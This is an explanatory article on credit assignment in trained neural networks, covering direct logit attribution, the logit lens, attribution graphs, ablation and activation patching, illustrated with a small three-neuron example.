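# Credit assignment in trained neural networks: how much each component contributes to the output

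## What credit means in a network that has finished learning

Credit assignment in a trained neural network means working out how much each component contributes to the network's output. A component is any part that someone has chosen to score, such as a single neuron, an attention head in a language model or a whole layer. The result is usually one number per component, called a credit score. Researchers use these scores to explain an output or find the source of a fault. They have no agreed way to compute the scores, and two respectable methods can give the same neuron very different scores on the same input.

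The term "credit assignment" comes from a problem about learning. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked how a machine could learn from a game of chess or checkers, where the only result is a win or a loss. The machine would have to divide credit for that result among the vast number of internal decisions that led to it. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each decision in a task with a million decisions would get a millionth. He thought this would work only if the machine's parts acted more or less independently, and that machines built that way are weak at solving problems.

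Minsky also described a program by Friedberg that generated random programs of 64 instructions and, whenever one worked, made its individual instructions more likely to come up again. On extremely simple problems, this took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, so rewarding them individually should not work well. Much the same difficulty comes up when people try to credit single neurons.

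### During training and after it

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) divides Minsky's credit assignment problem into the questions of which modifiable components of a learning system are responsible for its success or failure, and what changes to them improve performance.

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The connections between neurons have weights, which are numbers that multiply the values passing along them. Learning means finding weights that make the network behave as desired, and the standard method is backpropagation. It computes how fast the loss, a measure of how far the actual output is from the desired one, would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Schmidhuber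 dates the method to the 1960s and 1970s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that under this procedure, neurons in the middle of a network come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying those features.

After training stops, the weights are fixed, and assigning credit means determining which parts of the network are responsible for a given output or ability. The derivatives from backpropagation are not enough to determine this. Once training has converged, the derivative of the average loss with respect to each weight is close to zero, whether the weight is essential to the network or does nothing.

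Both senses of credit are still in use. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, mentions the credit due to neurons for a successful decision, but favors reserving the term for finding the parameters that most help improve performance, since learning happens by changing connections. That second sense doesn't apply once the weights are fixed.

In *Credit Assignment for Trained Neural Networks Based on Koopman Operator Theory*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied the older term "credit assignment" to trained networks, scoring whole layers by fitting linear models to them. They wrote that the problem had received little attention, which was truer of the term than of the subject. By 2016 researchers were already inspecting individual neurons and finding ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount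 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms. They point out that researchers have to look inside networks because designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

### Repair, specification and verification

Liang and colleagues wanted credit scores for practical purposes, including repair, which means changing a trained network's parameters to remove a fault. If a network misreads one kind of road sign, for example, whoever repairs it wants to change only a few of what may be millions of weights, to preserve what the network already does correctly. Credit scores can suggest where to make the change, but they may be a poor guide. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points to earlier work in which the components that experiments identified as causes were not the best places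 to edit.

A specification states precisely what a network must do on a set of inputs. For example, it might require that a slight change in brightness never change the label the network gives a picture. Somebody has to choose the inputs and the property, and Liang and colleagues want them to choose the inputs to which the network is most sensitive. Finding those inputs is a credit assignment problem.

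Verification means proving that the network meets its specification on every input in a given set. This set is often infinite, so neither testing nor credit scores measured on sample inputs can replace the proof. The scores might, however, show which parts of the network the proof should focus on.

Two groups of researchers use the word "patching" for different things. For Liang and colleagues, a patch is a minimal, lasting change to a network's parameters that makes some property hold which did not hold before. Activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes in detail, leaves the parameters unchanged. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some activations, then runs it on another input, overwrites the activations there with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes. Calling the lasting change a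 "repair" helps avoid confusion.

### The parts of a network

In the simplest kind of network, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives the output. In a network that chooses among answers, the output is a list of raw scores called logits, one per possible answer, which a final formula turns into probabilities.

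Most language models today use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are small networks of ordinary neurons that transform the vector at each position separately.

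Neither kind of component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream: at any point it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes one layer's step as a formula, which in words comes to

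stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of all its attention heads + output of its MLP block.

The logits depend only on the stream's final value, which is the sum of what each component adds. Reading off these addends isn't enough to assign credit, because later ones depend on earlier ones. A head in the tenth layer, for example, takes its input from a stream to which nine layers have already added. An early component therefore affects the output both through what it adds and through what later components add because of it.

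### What every score depends on

Before any method can produce a number, somebody has to make four choices, and the number can change with each of them.

An experimenter first chooses which unit to score, which can be the whole residual stream at one layer and position, an MLP block, a head or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse units and then refining. Scores for small units need not add up to the score of the large unit that contains them. For example, two neurons with opposite effects may each look important even though together they have no effect.

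A component's score also depends on the output metric, the single number whose value the score explains. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is a good metric for studying how the network picks the right name, because it gives no credit to a component that raises both names equally. The probability of "Mary" would credit that component. Probability can also misrepresent the size of a contribution, since a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute. Accuracy is cruder still, because it can give all the credit to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most,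 but they warn that a change that simply damages the network can improve it by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

Measuring a component's credit also requires a reference value to represent its absence. Zero has no special meaning for most components, so setting an activation to zero is an arbitrary choice. The average over many inputs is somewhat better, but it can be a state the network never enters. In an example Mueller repeats, the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their average is the centre. The remaining option is to use the activation from another input, but the choice of input then determines which components get credit. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", using activations from the same words in Italian gives credit to components that register the language, while using activations from "The Louvre is in" gives credit to those that process the landmark.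 Components that respond identically to the original prompt and its replacement score zero, even if the output depends heavily on them.

A component's score also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A score from one prompt applies only to that prompt. Measuring a component's contribution to an ability requires a range of inputs, and the choice of range can change the result. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts names of countries. The two detectors may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but they would respond differently to a more varied set.

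### Four questions

Even with those choices made, "how much does it contribute?" can mean several things.

Crediting a component with a behaviour can mean that the component is necessary, so that removing it breaks the behaviour. It can also mean that the component is sufficient, so that restoring its activation alone brings the behaviour back in a run where it was missing. A component can be necessary without being sufficient, as an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Corrupting either one loses the answer, so both are necessary. If the network is then run on random words, restoring only the neuron's activation from the original run brings back "Prize", but restoring only the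 head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron passes the sufficiency test partly because its activation already includes the effect of the head's output.

Sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to a neuron's activation, or how fast the output would change if the activation changed slightly. It can be large even when the activation is zero and the neuron is adding nothing to the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) therefore distinguishes sensitivity from contribution. In its maps of how an image drives a network, a pixel's contribution is approximately the sensitivity multiplied by the pixel's value.

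Credit can also mean a component's share of the output. This is close to the word's everyday meaning, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses it this way, for the amount a component contributes to the logit of a chosen token. But a share is measured against a total, and when some contributions are negative, the choice of total is a matter of convention. Suppose the positive contributions to a logit add up to 100 and the negative ones to −95. The net is 5, and a few of the largest positive contributions will exceed it.

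*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ranks the components of one language model by their contribution to each of 115 predictions, then counts how many of the top-ranked components are needed to reach 90 percent of the total. It takes tens of components if the total is the net sum of the contributions, but tens of thousands, half of all the components in the model, if the total is the sum of their sizes regardless of sign. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a claim that a handful of components "account for" a prediction depends on which total is used. Whether that handful is sufficient to produce the prediction without the others requires a separate measurement.

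### A network with three neurons

A very small network is enough to show the problem. Two neurons, h1 and h2, both have activation 1. A third neuron, h3, comes later and takes its input from both. The output y is the sum of the two early neurons minus the late one:

y = h1 + h2 − h3, where h3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1).

With h1 = h2 = 1, h3 is also 1, and y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

If we remove h1 by setting it to 0 and recompute h3, we get h3 = max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and y = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the same output as before. If we also remove h2, h3 stays at 0, so y = 0.

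Removing h1 alone leaves the output at 1, so by that measure h1 contributed nothing. The same is true of h2 by symmetry, so neither neuron gets any credit for the output. Removing both neurons eliminates the output, so by that measure the pair contributed all of it, but this doesn't show how to divide the credit between them.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Taking away one rock would not save the bottle, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Engineers would call the small network an OR gate because, for activations of 0 and 1, its output is 1 whenever at least one of h1 and h2 is 1.

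Mueller, writing in 2024, thought redundancy was very common in trained networks but knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where several components were active together and each was fully sufficient. Usually their effects add up, so removing any one of them visibly changes the output. There was good evidence for a related pattern, in which backup heads take over when an experimenter disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these heads and cite a measurement in which the compensation offset about 70 percent of the loss, compared with all of it in the three-neuron network.

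In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using the task with John and Mary. They found groups that behave like OR gates: cutting one connection into such a group changed the output very little. This is partly true by definition, since they counted a connection as part of an OR gate if restoring it had an effect and removing it did not. But they also looked up what the connected components do, which was more informative. The connections into an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect if the components were spares for one another.

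## Adding up what each component writes to the output

Some credit scores can be computed without removing any components. When the output is a sum, each component can be scored by the term it contributes, and one run of the network is enough to compute every term. In the three-neuron network, y = h1 + h2 − h3 and every activation is 1, so h1 and h2 each score +1 and h3 scores −1. These scores add up to the output, y = 1.

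Removal gave h1 a score of 0, while the sum gives it 1. Both scores are correct. h1 adds 1 to the output, but it also keeps h3 switched on, and h3 subtracts 1. Removal measures the two effects together, while the sum counts the second as h3's contribution.

### From the residual stream to a logit

A transformer's final residual stream is also a sum, and two steps turn it into logits. First, normalisation subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by its own learned constant, called a gain. The network then computes the logit for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the result with that token's learned unembedding vector.

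A dot product with a sum splits into one dot product per term. The division is the obstacle, because the standard deviation depends on the whole stream. The usual solution is to take the standard deviation from the actual run and treat it as a constant. Everything after the stream is then linear, and each component has its own share of the logit. This is direct logit attribution. In the version that *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses, the credit of a component for token t is

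credit = c · d, where d = g ⊙ (u − ū) / σ.

Here c is the vector the component adds to the stream (minus the average of its entries), u is the unembedding vector of t, ū is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, g holds the gains, σ is the fixed standard deviation, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Subtracting ū removes credit for raising all logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities. If the output metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John" replaces u − ū.

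Suppose a stream has only two entries, the gains are all 1, and the normalisation divides by the root mean square of the entries. The unembedding vector is (3, 1) for "Mary" and (1, 2) for "John". The components' outputs add up to (4, 4), whose root mean square is 4, so each dot product is divided by 4.

| Component | Adds to the stream | Credit for "Mary" | Credit for "John" | Credit for the difference |
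|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attention head | (4, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| MLP block | (−1, 3) | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Sum | (4, 4) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The MLP block gets no credit for the "Mary" logit, but it counts against "Mary" in the difference because it raises "John".

The fixed scale matters too. If we remove the head and leave the other two vectors unchanged, the stream becomes (0, 4) and its root mean square falls to about 2.8. The difference between the logits is then about −1.4, but subtracting the head's credit from the total predicts −1. Removing part of the stream increases the effect of everything left in it on the logits. This can distort measurements on real models. When *Through the Looking Glass* compared actual drops in GPT-2's logits with the drops that the credit scores predicted, the ratio was negative. The paper therefore measures damage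 by the gap between a token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, which doesn't change when all logits shift together.

### The logit lens and the sum over paths

A 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by a writer known as nostalgebraist, popularized reading a network's internal vectors through its unembedding. The post took the residual stream after each layer of GPT-2 and converted it to logits as if the network ended there, a method nostalgebraist called the logit lens. In early layers, the top predictions were often nonsense or words that only fit the grammar. By the middle layers they were often reasonable, and later layers refined them. After "model with 175", for example, an intermediate prediction was "million", though the right answer was "billion" and the final layers predicted a comma. At a fixed scale, the change in a token's logit from one layer to the next is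 the credit of the layer in between. Nostalgebraist later extended the work to the separate contributions of attention and MLP blocks.

The logit lens only works if directions in the stream mean much the same in the middle of the network as at the end. Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why they might: each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, and the usual training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. The lens works less well on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's solution was to train a separate translation from each layer into the final layer's terms.

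Direct logit attribution adds up correctly even in such a model, because every component's output ends up in the final stream. But a component in the middle may write information in a form that only later layers can use. Its dot product with the unembedding vector may be close to zero even if the information is important.

Elhage and colleagues extended the addition in transformers that had attention heads but no MLP blocks. They multiplied out the layers to express the logits as a sum over paths from the input tokens to the output. In a one-layer model, one path runs directly from the token vector to the unembedding and can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds one more path. A two-layer model also has paths that pass through a head in each layer, so an early head can get credit for information that a later head passes on.

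This expansion relies on freezing the attention patterns. If we run the model once to record how much each position attends to the others, then run it again with those numbers held constant, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Because the patterns are frozen, the sum doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

*Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2025) uses direct logit attribution in a typical way. Arnold and Gröbner gave Gemma-2, a Google model with two billion parameters, 100 prompts like one in which a carpenter has a saw, a beam has a notch, and the carpenter cuts the beam with a... The model could continue with the instrument ("saw") or the attribute ("notch"). For each of the model's 208 heads, they took the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vectors of both words and subtracted one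 result from the other. A head in the first layer contributed most towards the instrument.

They then multiplied that head's value vectors, which carry the information it moves, by negative numbers as low as −5. Instruments fell from 75 percent of the completions to 33 percent, and attributes rose from 4 to 36 percent. Changing other heads had much weaker effects. The experiment is good evidence that this head matters, but weaker evidence that its credit score is accurate. All 25 later layers could react to the change, so the experiment measured the head's total effect, while the score covers only its direct effect on the logits.

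### Attribution graphs

Freezing attention doesn't make a normal transformer linear, because the MLP blocks still contain nonlinear neurons. Scores for individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addressed both problems by replacing the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a model trained to imitate them.

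A transcoder consists of a very large number of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognize what makes a feature active, such as the word "digital" or a sum ending in 5. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the transcoder's imitation of the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real MLP outputs and penalizes it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 percent.

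With every MLP block replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which were prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. This is too inaccurate for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. The local model matches the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt. Because they built it to match, the agreement is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

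An attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the value

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t,

where the weight adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from any constant. The method thus does for every feature what direct logit attribution does for the output. Error terms have edges going out but none coming in, so the trail ends there.

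In one example, Anthropic's 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

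Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers score the nodes to decide which to keep. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight, then rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its rescaled weights. If the matrix A holds these weights, the sum over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ and so on. Pruning by this score typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

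The three-neuron network shows how much the choice of score matters. The output has edges of +1 from h1, +1 from h2 and −1 from h3. Since h3 is active, it simply equals h1 + h2 − 1, so its incoming edges are +1, +1 and −1, the last from the constant in its formula. There are now three ways to score h1:

- Its direct edge to the output is +1.
- With signs kept, its two paths contribute +1 directly and −1 through h3, which makes 0.
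- Its influence, with signs ignored, is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/3) = 4/9.

The signed paths give the same result as removal for h1, and also for h2. But the two paths from h1 and the two from h2 all cancel out, so the constant gets credit for the entire output of 1. The arithmetic is right, but few people would accept it as an explanation of what the network does.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

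Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features and observing the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output, so counting indirect paths improves the prediction. The direct edge, in turn, was a better predictor than the feature's activation. They also compared one feature's influence on another with how much removing the first changed the second's activation. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72.

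One test of an individual mechanism looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits.

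These tests are easier to pass than they look. The experimenters froze the attention patterns in the original model too, so a direct edge was almost certain to have the predicted effect, and only predictions about indirect effects through further features were likely to fail. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more trustworthy for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

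Sometimes a graph omits the computation we most want to explain. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connected the answer "B" to the "B" beside 1945 but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. For a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

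### Newer versions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma model that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise step by step. Both still freeze the attention patterns. Large graphs are also hard to fit in memory, which is partly why *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features.

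Other work tries to shrink the error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among the layers differently depending on the token. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error terms. On 100 prompts, the score was 0.617 with this method and 0.577 when the same total was divided among the layers in fixed amounts. A higher score means a more complete graph, but the features could still work differently from the MLP blocks they imitate.

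*ADAG* (2026) avoids the imitation by building graphs from the model's own MLP neurons. It leaves the model's forward run unchanged and treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant when tracing credit backwards. It then groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses features only for what differs between a base model and a reasoning model. Its edges also pass through the base model's MLP blocks, so they include some indirect effects that ordinary edges leave out. To trace credit through these blocks, it uses relevance propagation, a rule for passing credit backwards layer by layer.

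### What direct credit gets wrong

*Through the Looking Glass* tests plain direct logit attribution more thoroughly than most work. It mainly studies a 12-layer model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, which it divides into 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The credit scores identify components that matter. At the median, removing the 13 components with the most credit was enough to change a prediction, while removing 13 at random almost never did. Removing components with less than 5 percent of the credit for a token lowered its logit by about a third of a unit, and removing those with more than 15 percent lowered it by over two units.

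But removing several top components together lowered the token's logit by only 42 to 50 percent of their combined credit, because the remaining components changed their outputs and made up the rest. The scores were also a poor guide to which components suffice for a prediction. Keeping only the eight components with the most credit and zeroing all the others at that position reproduced the original token on just 7 percent of predictions. A search that also included the components supplying input to the top ones found sets that did reproduce the token, also with a median size of eight. Direct credit can't find these suppliers if they write nothing useful to the output themselves.

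Counting only direct writes to the output also favors late layers, because late components write more directly in the terms that the unembedding uses, while much of what early components do reaches the output through others. The later half of the model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components of each half had similar effects, changing 32 percent of predictions for the later half and 29 percent for the earlier half. The three-neuron network has the same pattern. Nothing comes after h3, so its credit of −1 matches the effect we measure by removing it, whereas h1 has a credit of +1 and an effect of 0. The paper didn't always find this imbalance in twelve models trained by other people, so it may not be universal.

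*Every Component Is a Lookup* scores a component by its effect on later components. For a later MLP block, it multiplies the component's output by the block's input weights and takes the length of the resulting vector. For a later attention head, it measures how much the component's output makes the head's attention scores vary across positions, because raising all the scores equally would not change where the head attends. It adds these up separately over all later MLP blocks and all later heads, which gives the component two scores, neither of which involves the output logits.

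The paper tested the scores by removing a component's output from the input of only the later MLP blocks, or only the later heads, and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average Spearman correlation between the scores and this drop in performance, among components of the same layer, was 0.86 to 0.96 for the MLP scores and 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention scores. In the largest model, with 156 removals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.86.

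These high correlations suggest that a component's influence on later ones can be measured from a single run. However, the test somewhat favored the scores. It used five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, and these are easier to rank correctly than components with similar scores. Each removal also cut exactly the connection that the score described. And because the test measured damage on text in general, the correlations don't show how much credit a component deserves for a particular answer.

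The paper scores input tokens by passing credit for a logit backwards from component to component until it reaches them. When positive and negative contributions almost cancel, their total is near zero, and dividing by it produces enormous shares. Without a lower limit on the divisor, the token scores did no better than chance in a small test on 15 prompts.

Tracing credit backwards corrects the neglect of early components, but it can give them too much credit. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, components in GPT-2 small's first layer received high credit, but they received it just as reliably on similar sentences with no repeated name to rule out. Components that earlier experiments had tied to the task received high credit much less often on those sentences, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6. The first layer seems to behave like the constant in h3, which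 receives credit whatever the question is. Detecting this required comparing each prompt with a matched one that lacked the task, and the paper had no such prompt for some tasks, such as completing a range of years with a later year.

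## Removing or replacing one component at a time

Adding up what the components write shows what each one puts into the output, but not what the network would do without it. To find that out, an experimenter has to take the component away and run the network again, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. In 1988 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky turned this idea into a credit score for neural networks, which they called relevance:

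relevance of a unit = error without the unit − error with the unit.

"Skeletonization" (Mozer and Smolensky, 1989) trims trained networks by deleting the least relevant units. It defines a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, so relevance is positive for a unit the network needs, zero for one that makes no difference, and negative for one that does harm. Most later methods keep this subtraction but differ in the output metric they use and, more importantly, in how they remove or replace the component.

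### What to put in the component's place

Later layers still need a value in place of an ablated component's output, and the simplest choice is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried zero ablation on attention heads in GPT-2 small and got noisy results. They suspected that later components relied on each head's average output as a constant, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs.

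Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. An average over those sentences would have kept the information that some name was repeated, which the network needs for its answer. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, averaging separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar the same.

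Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recounts the argument for this, that zeros and averages can both differ too much from any activation the network would produce. The result is noisy because it depends on which input supplies the replacement, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, replaces the activation with the constant that minimizes the network's loss. Any remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant, but the method requires searching for the best constant for every component.

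Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a single scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false, and looked at neurons that responded differently to the two. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, doesn't favor either answer. For a replacement value v in the run on the true statement, the dose is

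dose = (v − midpoint) / (half the difference between the two activations) = (v − 4) / 2.

The neuron's normal activation is a dose of +1, the activation from the false statement is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, so it inserts a signal for "false" at double strength as well as removing the signal for "true". Replacing the activation with an average over many statements gives a dose close to 0 for the typical pair, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair, especially if its two activations are close together. In standard ablations the researcher doesn't choose the dose, and it changes from pair to pair.

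Ablation can also put a network into a state that no input could produce. In the three-neuron network, setting h3 to 0 while h1 and h2 are both 1 gives y = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The intact network never outputs more than 1, because h3 cancels any excess. If another layer took y as its input, it would receive a value that never occurred in training, and we could learn little from its output about what h3 normally does.

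Similarly, removing a head from a transformer usually shrinks the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99 percent with mean ablation and on 91 percent with resampling. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been pushing that logit up.

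The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their experiments on five models with zero ablation, repeated them with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, which differs from the original in a known way. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses one such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted run but takes one component's activation from the clean run.

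The output metric here could be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The component's score is the share of the gap that the swap closes:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the metric is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after the swap, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A component that restores the clean answer completely scores 1. The score is negative if the swap makes the right answer even less likely.

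This direction of swap is called denoising, and it tests whether the component's clean activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way. The experimenter puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation was necessary. The three-neuron network shows how different the answers can be. Let h1 and h2 both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and swap only h1:

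| Output metric | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with corrupted h1 (noising) | Corrupted run with clean h1 (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the metric is the output y, which behaves like an OR gate, h1 gets no credit from noising and full credit from denoising. The results are reversed if the metric is the activation of h3, which behaves like an AND gate and needs both early neurons. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to classify connections, counting those that only noising finds as parts of AND gates.

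The order of testing can also affect the result of an automated search, because these searches often test components in turn and leave each change in place if it seems harmless. Suppose a search by noising starts with h1. Corrupting h1 doesn't change y, so the search discards h1 and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting h2 then takes y to 0, so h2 gets all the credit. If the search had started with h2, h1 would have got the credit instead. Chen and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for denoising, where a search finds only one of the two inputs to an AND gate.

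### Direct effects, indirect effects and single routes

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. The definitions that McGrath and colleagues use are easy to apply to the removal of h1:

- For the total effect, we set h1 to 0 and let h3 react, which leaves y at 1, as before.
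- For the direct effect, we set h1 to 0 but hold h3 at 1. Now y = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, a loss of 1.
- For the indirect effect, we leave h1 at 1 but set h3 to 0, the value it would take if h1 were gone. Now y = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, a gain of 1.

So h1 has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, because h3 falls and the resulting gain cancels the loss. The loss and the gain add up to the total here because the output is a sum, but they may not in a network where the two routes interact.

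McGrath and colleagues show that in a transformer, direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of removing a component, provided the normalisation scale stays fixed. Ablation measures the total effect. A component at an earlier position in the text can't directly affect the next token, since only attention heads can carry its output to the last position.

Path patching isolates one route through the network. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the experimenter picks a head and a target, which can be the logits or some later heads. The target receives the output that the head produced on a different prompt, while all other heads in between keep their original activations. Everything after the target then runs as normal. In the three-neuron network, we could pass the change in h1 only to h3, which gives y = 2, or only to the output, which gives y = 0.

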